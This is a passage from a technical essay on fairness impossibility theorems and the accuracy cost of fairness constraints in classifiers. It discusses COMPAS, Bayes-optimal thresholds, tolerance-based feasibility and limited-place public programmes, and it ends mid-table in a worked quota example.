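For a globally calibrated score, the bracket equals the mean squared error divided by the variance of $Y$. Dividing $\text{Cov}(Y,G)$ by that variance gives the difference in group shares, which completes the proof. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows, because if every violation is zero, either the mean squared error is zero or group A makes up the same share of both outcome classes, so base rates are equal.

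In the invented population of 2,000, group A makes up 500 of the 800 people with the outcome and 500 of the 1,200 without it, a difference in shares of 0.625 − 0.417 = 0.208. A score with a mean squared error of 0.20 has a budget of about 0.042. If the score is perfectly calibrated within groups, imbalance takes up the whole budget. The two imbalance weights add up to 0.24, so people in group A must score on average about 17 points higher on a 100-point scale than people in group B with the same outcome. An error of 0.20 is high, since giving everyone the overall base rate of 0.4 would produce an error of 0.24. The base rates are closer together in ProPublica's counts, where the same error would imply a gap of about 10 points.

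### How the budget divides

Elzayn and Goldin extend the identity to decisions by turning each decision into a two-valued score. Everyone selected gets the overall precision as a score, and everyone else gets the share of unselected people who have the outcome. Miscalibration then consists of the gap in precision and the gap in outcome rates among the people *not* selected. The examples from the previous section work out as follows:

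| | MSE | Budget | Miscalibration | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score calibrated within groups | 0.151 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Decisions with error rates of 20% in both groups | 0.156 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Decisions with equal precision and equal false negative rates | 0.180 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

The top two rows describe the same decisions. The score that accounts for group is slightly more accurate than the pooled score, and using it moves the whole budget from miscalibration to imbalance. The classifier with equal precision is the least accurate and has the largest budget. Two thirds of that budget comes from a gap among people the classifier does not select, of whom 30% in group A have the outcome, compared with 13% in group B. Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe argued about this gap.

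Accepting more of one gap to reduce the other also changes which group is harmed. Suppose a high score leads to detention. Positive imbalance means that people in group A score higher than people in group B with the same outcome, which harms group A. Positive miscalibration means that people in group B have the outcome less often than people in group A with the same score, so the score overstates group B's risk relative to group A's. A court that reduces imbalance by accepting more miscalibration therefore shifts the harm from group A to group B.

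The identity adds violations with their signs, so they can cancel. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 50%, which makes the budget zero, and the score takes two values:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring 0.7 (with the outcome) | 800 (500) | 200 (200) |
| People scoring 0.3 (with the outcome) | 200 (0) | 800 (300) |

The score is globally calibrated, but people in group A score 24 points higher on average than people in group B with the same outcome. At each score, the outcome is also 37.5 points less common in group A than in group B. Both violations harm group A, but they cancel because they enter the sum as +0.06 and −0.06.

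The budget is therefore a minimum for the violations when their signs are ignored, and the actual violations can be far larger. Elzayn and Goldin treat such offsets as a consequence of the algebra and take no position on whether they are ethically acceptable. They add that a regulator concerned about the largest gap can target it directly. Their description of accuracy and fairness as complements needs the same qualification, because a more accurate score lowers the minimum but does not guarantee smaller gaps.

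### Testing the identity on COMPAS and other data

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on the COMPAS and Adult datasets, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. They trained logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests and boosted trees on growing numbers of features, always leaving out group membership, and recalibrated each model. On all four datasets, the measured total stayed close to the predicted line. The identity holds by algebra for a globally calibrated score, so this result mainly confirms that the recalibration and the estimates were good enough. On the COMPAS data, adding features reduced both the error and the total, and changed how the total was split between miscalibration and the two imbalances.

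Elzayn and Goldin also ran nine fairness methods from two public toolkits. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other and to reduce accuracy, which raised the total. They then trained a logistic regression with an adjustable penalty on imbalance. As they raised the penalty, imbalance fell, miscalibration grew, and the total rose because the model became less accurate. When they penalized only the gap among people with the outcome, the gap among people without it also shrank in some datasets. In the COMPAS data, that second gap moved the other way, far enough to change sign.

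The identity implies that an intervention that leaves the mean squared error unchanged cannot change the net total of unfairness, only move unfairness between criteria. In the example with equal base rates, the two violations cancelled each other, so a different score with the same error could remove both. "Accuracy" here means mean squared error, so an intervention may keep the share of correct decisions constant and still enlarge the budget.

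### Outcomes with more than two values

The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity. In a counterexample by Elzayn and Goldin, the outcome, which could be the fraction of a loan that a borrower repays, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The only feature shows whether the outcome is above one half, so the score is 0.75 for people above it and 0.25 for people below. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome.

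The groups' average outcomes are 0.70 and 0.30, and the score is far from perfect. Even so, it is calibrated within groups, because people with the same score have the same average outcome in both. It is also balanced at every outcome, because people with the same outcome always get the same score. Its errors occur only within each half, where the groups do not differ.

For such outcomes, the budget is the covariance between group A's share at each outcome and the average prediction error there, so higher accuracy can increase the budget. The example depends on a score that jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 exactly where the mix of groups changes. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns if both group A's share only rises or only falls as the outcome increases, and the average score never changes by more than the outcome does. Many ordinary regression models probably meet the condition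 on scores, because they pull predictions towards the mean.

### What a tolerance allows

The identity also shows how accurate a score must be to keep its violations within a tolerance. In the invented population, a score that is calibrated within groups must have a mean squared error of at most 0.058 to keep both imbalances within five points. If miscalibration may also reach five points at every score, the limit rises to about 0.12. If each of these tolerances is ten points, the limit is 0.235, which almost any score meets, since a useless one has an error of 0.24. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a similar bound that does not require global calibration. In both bounds, the permitted error is proportional to the tolerances and inversely proportional to the base-rate gap.

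Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, study tolerances for decisions. They argue that practitioners seldom need exact equality and that, without it, the impossibility theorems are a much weaker obstacle than most researchers assume. Their main theorem concerns gaps in false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy. A group's accuracy is

$$\text{ACC}=1-p\,\text{FNR}-(1-p)\,\text{FPR}.$$

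Let group 2 have a base rate $p_2$ that is higher than group 1's by $\varepsilon$, and write $e$ for the gap between the groups in each measure. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

$$\varepsilon\,(\text{FPR}_1-\text{FNR}_1)=e_{\text{ACC}}+p_2\,e_{\text{FNR}}+(1-p_2)\,e_{\text{FPR}}.$$

If no gap exceeds the tolerance $\gamma$, the right-hand side is at most $2\gamma$ in size. The false positive and false negative rates of group 1 can then differ by at most $2\gamma/\varepsilon$. On a square with one error rate along each side, the permitted pairs form a band around the diagonal where the two rates are equal. The excluded corners are two triangles that together cover $(1-2\gamma/\varepsilon)^2$, so the band's area is

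$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\gamma}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2=\frac{4\gamma}{\varepsilon}-\frac{4\gamma^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a base-rate gap of 0.2, the band covers 75% of the square at a tolerance of 0.05 and all of it at a tolerance of 0.1.

This is weaker evidence against the impossibility theorems than it appears, because the three criteria are compatible even at zero tolerance. The band then shrinks to the diagonal, where the invented classifier with error rates of 20% lies, with 80% accuracy in both groups. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) likewise finds that some sets of three criteria can hold exactly when base rates are unequal. One such set is predictive parity, equal false positive rates and equal overall accuracy. Replacing equal overall accuracy with demographic parity makes the set impossible.

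The area also includes useless classifiers. Tossing a coin for each person gives error rates of 50%, in the middle of the band, and half of the band consists of classifiers that do worse than selecting people at random. The area also does not depend on the features, so a pair of error rates such as 2% and 3% counts as feasible even if no classifier could achieve them with the available information.

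The criteria do conflict when precision replaces accuracy, and Bell and colleagues found no formula for the area in that case. They instead rounded every rate to a whole percentage point and used a solver to list all the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups, counting each combination as one feasible model. Over all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 models at zero tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 at a tolerance of 0.1. Part of this growth is automatic, since a looser tolerance can only admit more combinations.

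At a fixed tolerance, base rates of 40% and 50% left more feasible models than base rates of 10% and 20%, although both pairs differ by 10 percentage points. At a tolerance of 0.05, 7,554 feasible models had a precision below 25%, and 10,007 had a precision of 75% or more. This fits Elzayn and Goldin's identity, since a more accurate model has less unfairness to distribute.

### Fair selections in real records

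Bell and colleagues next looked for fair selections in five datasets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese student records, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and a US census survey. These provided 16 prediction tasks and 32 combinations of a task with a way of dividing people into groups. For each combination, an optimization program chose a fixed number of people to maximize precision. It had to keep each group's false positive rate, false negative rate and precision between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. It also had to include at least 30% false positives, because it was given everyone's outcome and would otherwise have chosen perfectly.

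In 15 combinations, a fair selection with no loss of precision existed at every size tested. In 14 it existed only at some sizes, and in three at none. The table shows the three failures and some instructive successes:

| Task and groups | Base rates | Share of people selected for which a fair selection existed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian-language exam, by sex | 4.3% and 10.7% | None |
| German exam, urban and rural | 8.6% and 27.0% | None |
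| Loan default, by education | 10.5% to 25.4% | None |
| Diabetes, by sex | 44.8% and 90.1% | 5% to 10% |
| Travel time, by race | 48.5% to 69.2% | 5% to 55% |
| Income, by sex | 35.8% and 47.1% | All |

The ratio of the highest base rate to the lowest separates the failures from the successes better than the gap in percentage points does. The Ukrainian-language exam failed with a gap of 6 points, while travel time succeeded over a wide range with a gap of 21. The ratio was at least 2.4 in all three failures and about 2 or less in every other case. Allowing a precision of 85% instead of 70% made small selections possible for the German exam but not for the other two failures.

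The theorem uses differences, but Bell and colleagues used ratios in their tests because a difference can hide a large disparity when rates are low. However, a ratio of false negative rates can hide a large disparity when those rates are high. If a small programme reaches 5% of the people in need in one group and 20% in another, the false negative rates are 95% and 80%. Their ratio is 0.84, which passes, although people in need are four times as likely to get help in the second group. The test is therefore easier to pass when a programme has few places.

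Base-rate gaps are usually wider between finer groups. Bell and colleagues also divided people in the census survey by race and sex together, and all five tasks still had at least one workable selection size. For income, the largest gap between groups rose from 20 to 30 points, and the largest workable selection fell from 50% of people to 35%.

All these results concern whether fair selections exist. The program chose people using their known outcomes and none of their features, so the five datasets contributed only group sizes and base rates. Invented records with the same counts would have given the same results. Bell and colleagues infer that a model exists for every fair selection because some function could map each person's row number to the right decision, but such a function could not be applied to anyone new. They acknowledge that finding a usable model remains an open problem.

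### What a model can reach

The invented population shows how far apart existence and attainability can be. Suppose an agency knows only each person's group and the original classifier's decision, and may randomize. It wants the most accurate decisions possible while keeping the gaps in precision and in both error rates within a tolerance:

| Tolerance | People with the outcome selected, of 800 | Correct decisions |
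|---|---|---|
| No limit | 640 | 80% |
| 10 points | 649 | 78% |
| 5 points | 245 | 66% |
| Exact equality | 0 | 60% |

With a tolerance of ten points, the conflict almost disappears. The agency selects some extra people in group A, mostly wrongly, which lowers that group's precision from 80% to 73%. With a tolerance of five points, it must lower group A's precision to 68%. To keep the false positive rates close enough, it must also select far fewer people, which cuts recall to 29% in group A and 34% in group B. Keeping recall near 80% at this tolerance would require features that allow a precision of about 85% in group A and 80% in group B. Yet the area formula gives 75% for these same settings, a tolerance of five points and a base-rate gap of 20.

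Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, tried to keep the gaps in demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity small at the same time. They sorted a trained model's scores into bins and moved some people at random to other bins, with different probabilities for each group. They chose these probabilities on training data and then applied them to people the model had not seen.

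They measured each gap in the bin where it was largest, so the figures are not comparable with gaps in selection or error rates. For ranking quality they used the AUC, the probability that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it. The results on new people, from two comparisons with other fairness methods, were:

| | Comparison 1, before / after | Comparison 2, before / after |
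|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.747 / 0.747 | 0.832 / 0.831 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.012 / 0.009 | 0.021 / 0.011 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.027 / 0.017 | 0.033 / 0.014 |
| Predictive parity gap | 0.109 / 0.099 | 0.147 / 0.155 |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that trade-offs between definitions of fairness can be negligible in practice. Their results support this for demographic parity and equalized odds, whose gaps fell by a quarter to just over half with almost no loss of ranking quality. The predictive parity gap, by far the largest at the start, changed by no more than the reported margins of error. The accounting identity implies roughly this pattern when accuracy barely changes, since differences then shrink among people with the same outcome but little or not at all among people with the same score.

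## What a fairness constraint costs the best possible classifier

Many things besides a fairness constraint can affect a trained model's accuracy, such as a small sample or a poor choice of algorithm. To isolate the constraint's effect, theorists compare the Bayes-optimal classifier with the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint. The difference in accuracy between the two is the minimum that any algorithm using the same features must lose to meet the constraint.

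### One threshold or one per group

In this section, $p$ is one person's true probability of the outcome, and $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the base rates of groups A and B. The Bayes-optimal classifier selects everyone whose $p$ is above one half, whatever their group.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) extends this threshold rule to courts that detain defendants before trial. Each violent crime prevented counts as a gain of 1, and each detention counts as a loss of $c$, a number between 0 and 1. Detaining a defendant with risk $p$ is then worth $p-c$ on average, so the court does best by detaining everyone whose risk is above $c$. Maximizing accuracy is the special case in which $c$ is one half.

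Under demographic parity, the court must detain the same share of each group. It still does best by detaining the riskiest people within each group, which means setting a separate risk threshold for each group.

Equal false positive rates also lead to group-specific thresholds. Suppose a rule detains a defendant with a 20% risk and releases others in the same group with a 60% risk. Detaining the first defendant adds 0.8 expected false positives and prevents 0.2 expected crimes. If the court releases that defendant and detains two of the others instead, expected false positives stay at 0.8 and expected crimes prevented rise to 1.2. The benefit of preventing one more crime exceeds the cost $c$ of detaining one more person. A swap of this kind improves any rule that does not apply a threshold within each group.

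Equalized odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups, and using one threshold per group usually cannot equalize both. The method of Hardt and colleagues therefore decides some cases at random.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that the unconstrained rule is fair in one sense, because it holds everyone to the same standard. If a court detained white defendants at a risk of 10% or more and Black defendants at 20% or more, it would treat two people with a 15% risk differently because of their race. But a single threshold protects people only if the probabilities are accurate for both groups. In an example from the same paper, 20% of each group reoffends and the court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. Its risk score separates Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but assigns 20% to every white defendant without using what is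 known about them. The score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants.

### The price of one changed decision

Selecting a person is correct with probability $p$, and not selecting them is correct with probability $1-p$. Changing a decision from the better option to the worse one therefore lowers the expected number of correct decisions by

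$$|p-(1-p)|=|2p-1|.$$

The change loses no correct decisions on average for someone at 0.50, a tenth of one at 0.55, and nine tenths at 0.95. Starting with the people closest to the threshold therefore narrows a gap in selection rates with the least loss of accuracy. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, use the same calculation to search for fairer models among those with nearly equal accuracy.

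Group size matters too, because one changed decision moves the selection rate of a small group further than that of a large one. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, derive the best thresholds under demographic parity. If group A has the higher selection rate and the groups make up shares $w_A$ and $w_B$ of the population, the thresholds are

$$\frac12+\frac{t}{2w_A}\ \text{ for group A}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac12-\frac{t}{2w_B}\ \text{ for group B},$$

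where $t$ is just large enough to bring the gap within the tolerance. The smaller group's threshold moves further.

Now suppose the groups are equal in size and the density of probabilities near the threshold is $f$ in each. A density of 1 means that 1% of the group falls in each band one percentage point wide, such as 0.50 to 0.51. Raising group A's threshold by $s$ and lowering group B's by $s$ changes the decisions of a share $fs$ of each group, which narrows the selection gap by $2fs$. The prices of these changes run from 0 to $2s$ and average $s$, so accuracy falls by $fs^2$. In terms of the gap closed, $g$, the loss is

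$$\text{loss of accuracy}=\frac{g^2}{4f}.$$

The loss of accuracy grows with the square of the threshold shift, while the disparity shrinks in proportion to it. With a density of 1, closing a 10-point gap moves each threshold by 0.05 and lowers accuracy by 0.25 points. Closing a 40-point gap moves the thresholds to 0.3 and 0.7 and lowers accuracy by 4 points, sixteen times as much. If the agency tolerates 5 points of that 40-point gap, the loss falls to about 3.1 points.

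For groups of unequal size, the loss becomes $w_Aw_B\,g^2/f$. If one group is a tenth of the population, closing a 10-point gap lowers overall accuracy by only 0.09 points. That average is misleading because the small group's threshold moves by 9 points and its accuracy falls by 0.81 points, while the large group's accuracy falls by 0.01 points.

The exact square depends on an even density around the threshold, but the general shape does not. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, and Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that the frontier is convex when disparity is a difference in selection rates or in recall, so each further point of disparity removed lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

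Accuracy can still fall quickly from the start if few people are near the threshold. Take the first invented classifier, with error rates of 20% in both groups, and suppose the agency knows only its decisions and each person's group. Selected people in group A then have a probability of 0.80, and nobody in either group has a probability close to one half. Closing the 12-point selection gap with the least loss of accuracy means rejecting 120 of the people selected in group A. Each rejection loses an average of 0.6 correct decisions, so the total loss is 72 out of 2,000 decisions, or 3.6 points of accuracy. With a density of 1 around the threshold, closing the same gap would lower accuracy by 0.36 points.

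### Alignment between the outcome and the group

Menon and Williamson relate the cost to how closely the outcome and the group attribute align. They first treat disparity as a prediction problem. Suppose someone sees only the decisions and guesses that selected people belong to group A and the others to group B. With the first invented classifier, the guess is wrong for 50% of group A and 38% of group B, an average of 44%. The selection gap always equals one minus twice this average error, here 12 points. Limiting the gap therefore limits how well someone can guess group membership from the decisions.

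Let $q$ be the probability that a person belongs to group A, given their features. Menon and Williamson show that the best constrained rule selects a person when

$$p-c>\lambda\,(q-\bar c),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the constraint and $\bar c$ is a constant that depends on the fairness measure. The loss is the average of $|p-c|$ over the people whose decisions the constraint changes, counting everyone else as zero. If the features that indicate a high $p$ also indicate membership of group A, the unconstrained decisions reveal a lot about the group, and the rule has to reverse many of them, including some for people far from the threshold. If $p$ and $q$ are unrelated, the unconstrained decisions reveal nothing and the constraint is free.

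In one of their examples, people are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1. Everyone to the right of 0 has the outcome, and everyone to the right of a point $t$ belongs to group A. When $t=0$, the group and the outcome coincide. The perfect rule selects all of group A and none of group B, and equalizing the selection rates would make half of all decisions wrong. When $t=0.5$, the perfect rule selects all of group A and a third of group B. Rejecting two thirds of group A, now a quarter of the population, equalizes the rates and makes a sixth of all decisions wrong. The error is lower partly because group A is smaller and partly because group membership matches the outcome less closely.

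In this example the loss grows linearly, because every changed decision is a full error. In a second version, the probability of the outcome rises gradually along the line. Some people are then close to the threshold, so the frontier starts out flat and then bends.

The accuracy lost to a fairness constraint depends more on how closely the groups' risk distributions match near the decision threshold than on whether their average risk is the same. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end. Under a single threshold, more people from that population were detained, and its false positive rate was higher. Equal base rates remove the conflict between criteria that Kleinberg and colleagues identified, but satisfying even one criterion can still reduce accuracy.

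### The Broward County estimates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated the loss from fairness constraints on ProPublica's records, and their figures became a standard example of a substantial loss. They took 3,377 defendants and trained a logistic regression to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model did not use race, and adding race did not improve it. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73.

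They then imagined a court that detains the 30% of defendants whom COMPAS would label medium or high risk in number, but chooses them with the new model. With one threshold for everyone, it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no later violent arrest, it would detain 32% and 14%. For each of three constraints, the researchers found the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime while keeping the number of detainees fixed. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of the data:

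| Constraint | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Under demographic parity, the court would detain about 5 lower-risk defendants per 100 in place of 5 higher-risk ones. A 9% rise in violent crime is serious, but someone who saw only the loss of accuracy might consider it modest. Suppose that under the single threshold, 10 of every 100 defendants are released and then arrested for a violent crime. A 9% rise adds 0.9 such people. Because the number of detainees is fixed, the court also detains 0.9 more people who would not have been arrested for one, so the share of correct decisions falls by 1.8 percentage points.

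The sample behind these estimates probably overstates reoffending, because it includes only defendants who either were arrested for a violent offense within two years or spent two full years outside custody without such an arrest. Barenstein found the same error in ProPublica's file. The estimates also measure reoffending by arrests, which may reflect where police look as well as what people do. All the constrained rules use the same model's scores, so a court cannot tell from the figures whether another model could have reduced the disparity with a smaller trade-off.

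### A lower bound under demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a bound that does not depend on the features or the algorithm. If a classifier selects both groups at the same rate, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the gap between their base rates:

$$\text{error}_A+\text{error}_B\ \ge\ |b_A-b_B|.$$

If half of a group has the outcome and a rule selects 40% of the group, it must miss at least 10% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. Let $r$ be the common selection rate. Then

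$$\text{error}_A+\text{error}_B\ \ge\ |r-b_A|+|r-b_B|\ \ge\ |b_A-b_B|,$$

where the last step holds because the detour from $b_A$ to $b_B$ through $r$ cannot be shorter than the direct distance. If the selection rates differ by $d$, the bound falls to $|b_A-b_B|-d$.

Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates in the invented population must add up to at least 20%, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. This restricts very accurate classifiers. If the groups are equal in size and the best unconstrained rule errs 5% of the time in each, demographic parity at least doubles the average error. A rule that errs 25% of the time in each group already meets the bound, since its error rates add up to 50%. For COMPAS, ProPublica's counts give error rates of 36% for Black defendants and 33% for white defendants, which add up to 69%, well above the base-rate gap of 12 points.

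Equalizing selection rates can reduce accuracy even when a classifier already satisfies the bound. The first invented classifier has error rates that add up to 40%, twice the minimum, and it still loses 3.6 percentage points of accuracy when the agency equalizes selection rates. The size of the loss depends on how much error each changed decision adds, whereas the bound only sets a minimum for the total error.

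Zhao and Gordon's own experiment illustrates the difference. They trained a neural network to predict high incomes in the Adult data, where the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. A second network tried to guess each person's sex from the first network's internal features, and the training penalized the first network when the guesses succeeded. They varied the weight of this penalty:

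| Weight of the penalty | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Selection gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 |

The results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they say, but the bound cannot explain the rising error, because the unpenalized network's errors already exceeded the minimum of 19.7%. The quadratic argument fits better. At a weight of 5, the network had closed nearly 16 points of the gap and lost 0.9 points of accuracy, which is the loss the formula gives for groups of this size if the density near the threshold is about 0.6.

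The last row mostly reflects the training method. Selecting a further 3.2% of women at random, on top of those selected by the network in the row above, would close the gap. Women are a third of the sample, so this would raise the overall error by at most 1.1 points, to 17.7%. The heavier penalty raised the error to 20.1% and left most of the gap.

### Criteria that a perfect predictor meets

A perfect predictor violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups. Enforcing parity then means deliberately replacing some of its correct decisions with errors. In the invented population, this lowers accuracy by 10 points, the smallest loss that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows.

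Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds and recall parity are always compatible with perfect prediction, because a perfect predictor makes no errors. So is *accuracy parity*, which requires equal overall error rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) presents it as an alternative to demographic parity for this reason. Better features can increase the accuracy lost to demographic parity, because they move people's probabilities away from the threshold. The loss from equalized odds disappears as prediction becomes perfect, though it may not fall with every improvement.

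Equalized odds lowers the accuracy of the best possible classifier when one group is harder to predict than the other. Suppose the best classifier has false positive and false negative rates of 10% in group A and 20% in group B, and the agency has no other information. Group B's error rates cannot fall, so the agency must raise group A's to 20%. With groups of equal size, accuracy drops from 85% to 80%, and nobody in group B gets a better decision. If both groups had started at 20%, the constraint would not have reduced accuracy, even with base rates of 50% and 30%.

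Recall parity is less demanding because it fixes only one rate. Rejecting someone whose probability of the outcome is $p$ removes $p$ expected true positives, so the accuracy lost per unit of recall is $|2p-1|/p$. This is still zero at the threshold, so closing a small recall gap, like closing a small selection gap, loses little accuracy. Zeng and colleagues show that the best rule again has one threshold per group, but the thresholds now depend on how many members of each group have the outcome, not just on group size.

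### When the model may not use group membership

Group-specific thresholds require the decision-maker to know each person's group and to act on it, which law or policy may forbid. Developers may still be allowed to use group membership in training. Menon and Williamson's rule covers this case, because it needs only $q$, the probability of membership that the other features imply. With equal groups and accuracy as the goal, the threshold from Zeng and colleagues becomes

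$$\frac12+t\,(2q-1),$$

where $p$ is now the probability given the features without group membership. Someone whose features say nothing about their group faces the ordinary threshold of one half. Someone who looks like a typical member of group A faces a stricter one, even if they belong to group B.

These mistakes increase the accuracy lost to the constraint. Suppose the features identify the group correctly for 80% of people in each group, and the density near the threshold is 1. To close a 10-point selection gap, the rule must move the thresholds by 8.3 points instead of 5, because it moves them in the wrong direction for a fifth of each group. The loss of accuracy rises from 0.25 to 0.69 points. If the features carried no information about the group, no rule based on them could produce a selection gap.

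The best rule that ignores group membership cannot be more accurate than the best rule that may use it, since a rule with access to the group can always disregard it. Forbidding the use of group membership also changes the baseline, because the unconstrained classifier loses whatever information membership carried. In Broward County, membership carried no measurable information.

Menon and Williamson put the rule into practice by training one logistic regression to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combining the two. Changing the strength of the constraint does not require retraining either model. On German credit records, where the groups were people above and below the age of 25, the method did about as well as an existing one that builds the constraint into training. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025)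 extends the approach to several attributes at once, such as race and sex together, and to tolerances expressed as ratios. The threshold then depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to each combined group.

### The No-Free-Fairness bounds

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) traces disparity to the task, the limited sample and the choice of model. It measures disparity as a ratio $\varepsilon$, the average cost outside a group divided by the average cost inside it, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The cost can be any non-negative quantity, such as the error rate.

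The first theorem concerns a group for which even the best rule makes errors. If $e^*$ is the lowest error rate attainable in that group and $w$ is its share of the population, every rule satisfies

$$\text{overall error}\ \ge\ \begin{cases}\varepsilon\,e^* & \text{if }\varepsilon\le 1\\ (1-w)\,\varepsilon\,e^* & \text{if }\varepsilon>1.\end{cases}$$

If every group has the same error rate, the overall error rate equals that rate, which cannot be below $e^*$, the lowest error rate attainable in the group that is hardest to predict. Suppose the lowest attainable error rates are 30% in one group and 10% in another of the same size. Without a constraint, the best overall error rate is 20%. Requiring equal error rates raises it to at least 30%, and at 30% all the extra errors are in the group that is easier to predict.

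Than concludes that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair". This claim is stronger than the inequality supports, because two groups with best error rates of 20% each are already at parity with no loss of accuracy. The theorem is also of little use for the other criteria. Than notes that demographic parity can be expressed by counting every selection as an error, and unequal recall by counting every missed person as one. The lowest attainable error is then zero, since a rule can select nobody or everybody, and the bound is trivial. The theorem does establish a minimum loss of accuracy under accuracy parity when one group is harder to classify than the other, even if their base rates are equal.

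The second theorem assumes that a perfect rule exists but the learner has only a finite sample. The proof divides everyone outside the group into at least twice as many cells as there are training examples and gives each cell a random outcome. At least half of the cells are missing from the sample, and the learner can only guess there, so it errs on at least a quarter of the people outside the group. To avoid division by very small numbers, the ratio's denominator is the group's own error or a floor $c$, whichever is higher. In the worst case, the expected ratio is at least ¼. This bound does not by itself establish any disparity, because a learner with equally high errors in both groups would have a ratio of 1 and still satisfy it.

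Than argues from this theorem that fairness conflicts with sample size, because strict control of the ratio could require exponentially more data. The argument relies on a lower bound of $(1-w)c/4$ on the worst-case overall error. But $c$ affects only how disparity is measured, not the learner's error, and the bound holds for every $c$ up to 1. Setting $c=1$ therefore shows that the worst-case error is at least $(1-w)/4$ for any sample size. This obstacle comes from learning without any assumptions about the data, so relaxing the fairness measure would not remove it.

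The third theorem repeats the first for a restricted family of models, with $e^*$ now the lowest error any model in the family can reach in the group. A linear model may fit one group well and another badly because the second group's outcomes depend on a combination of features that the model cannot represent. Requiring equal error rates would then reduce accuracy within that family, even if it would not reduce the accuracy of the best possible classifier. A more flexible model could lower the second group's errors and reduce the disparity without making the first group's predictions worse.

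## Programmes with limited places, where the measured cost was near zero

A fairness constraint should reduce accuracy only slightly when the gap between groups is modest and many people score close to the cut-off. Rodolfa and colleagues measured this reduction in the records of public programmes that offer help to a fixed number of people, $k$. They judged each model by its precision among the $k$ people with the highest scores and chose recall parity as the fairness criterion. In all four settings they greatly reduced the disparity in recall, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point.

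### Four programmes

Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to people released from jail before they were jailed again. San Jose, California, cannot inspect all of its roughly 4,500 apartment buildings and other multi-unit properties every year, and wanted to find the most dangerous ones early. El Salvador's Ministry of Education could not afford to support every pupil at risk of leaving school. The fourth programme, which is hypothetical, would advise teachers whose appeals on DonorsChoose, a US crowdfunding site for classroom supplies, seem unlikely to be fully funded. Rodolfa and colleagues added it because its data are public, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

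| | Johnson County | San Jose | El Salvador | DonorsChoose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Jail booking within 12 months | Housing violation within a year | Not returning to school next year | Not fully funded within 4 months |
| Base rate | 12% | 43% | 25% | 24% |
| Places | 500 | 500 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Groups | White and non-white people | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods | Pupils much older than their classmates, and others | Poorer schools and others |
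| Cohorts tested | 10 | 9 | 5 | 10 |

The models' precision was about twice the base rate in three settings and more than four times the base rate in Johnson County. Even so, such programmes reach only a small share of the people who need them. In El Salvador, about 75,000 of the roughly 300,000 pupils in each yearly cohort leave school. A list of 10,000 pupils with a precision of 50% would include 5,000 of those who leave, a recall of about 7%. When recall is this low, a difference between groups looks small in percentage points, so Rodolfa and colleagues report the ratio between the groups' recall.

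### Filling the places

If a programme ranks everyone by score and stops after $k$ people, it may reach far more of the need in one group than in another. Rodolfa and colleagues give each group its own quota of places. They calculate the quotas from a past cohort whose outcomes they know:

1. Within each group, rank people from the highest score to the lowest.
2. For each person, note the recall reached at that point, meaning the share of the group's people with the outcome found so far.
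3. Merge the lists in order of recall, starting with the lowest, and take the first $k$ people.
4. Count how many of them come from each group. These counts are the quotas.

In the next cohort, the programme fills each group's quota with that group's highest-scored people.

Suppose a tutoring programme has nine places. In last year's records, 5 pupils in group A and 10 in group B left school, and the top of each ranking looked like this:

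| Rank in group | A: left school? | A: recall so far | B: left school? | B: recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 20% | Yes | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | Yes | 20% |
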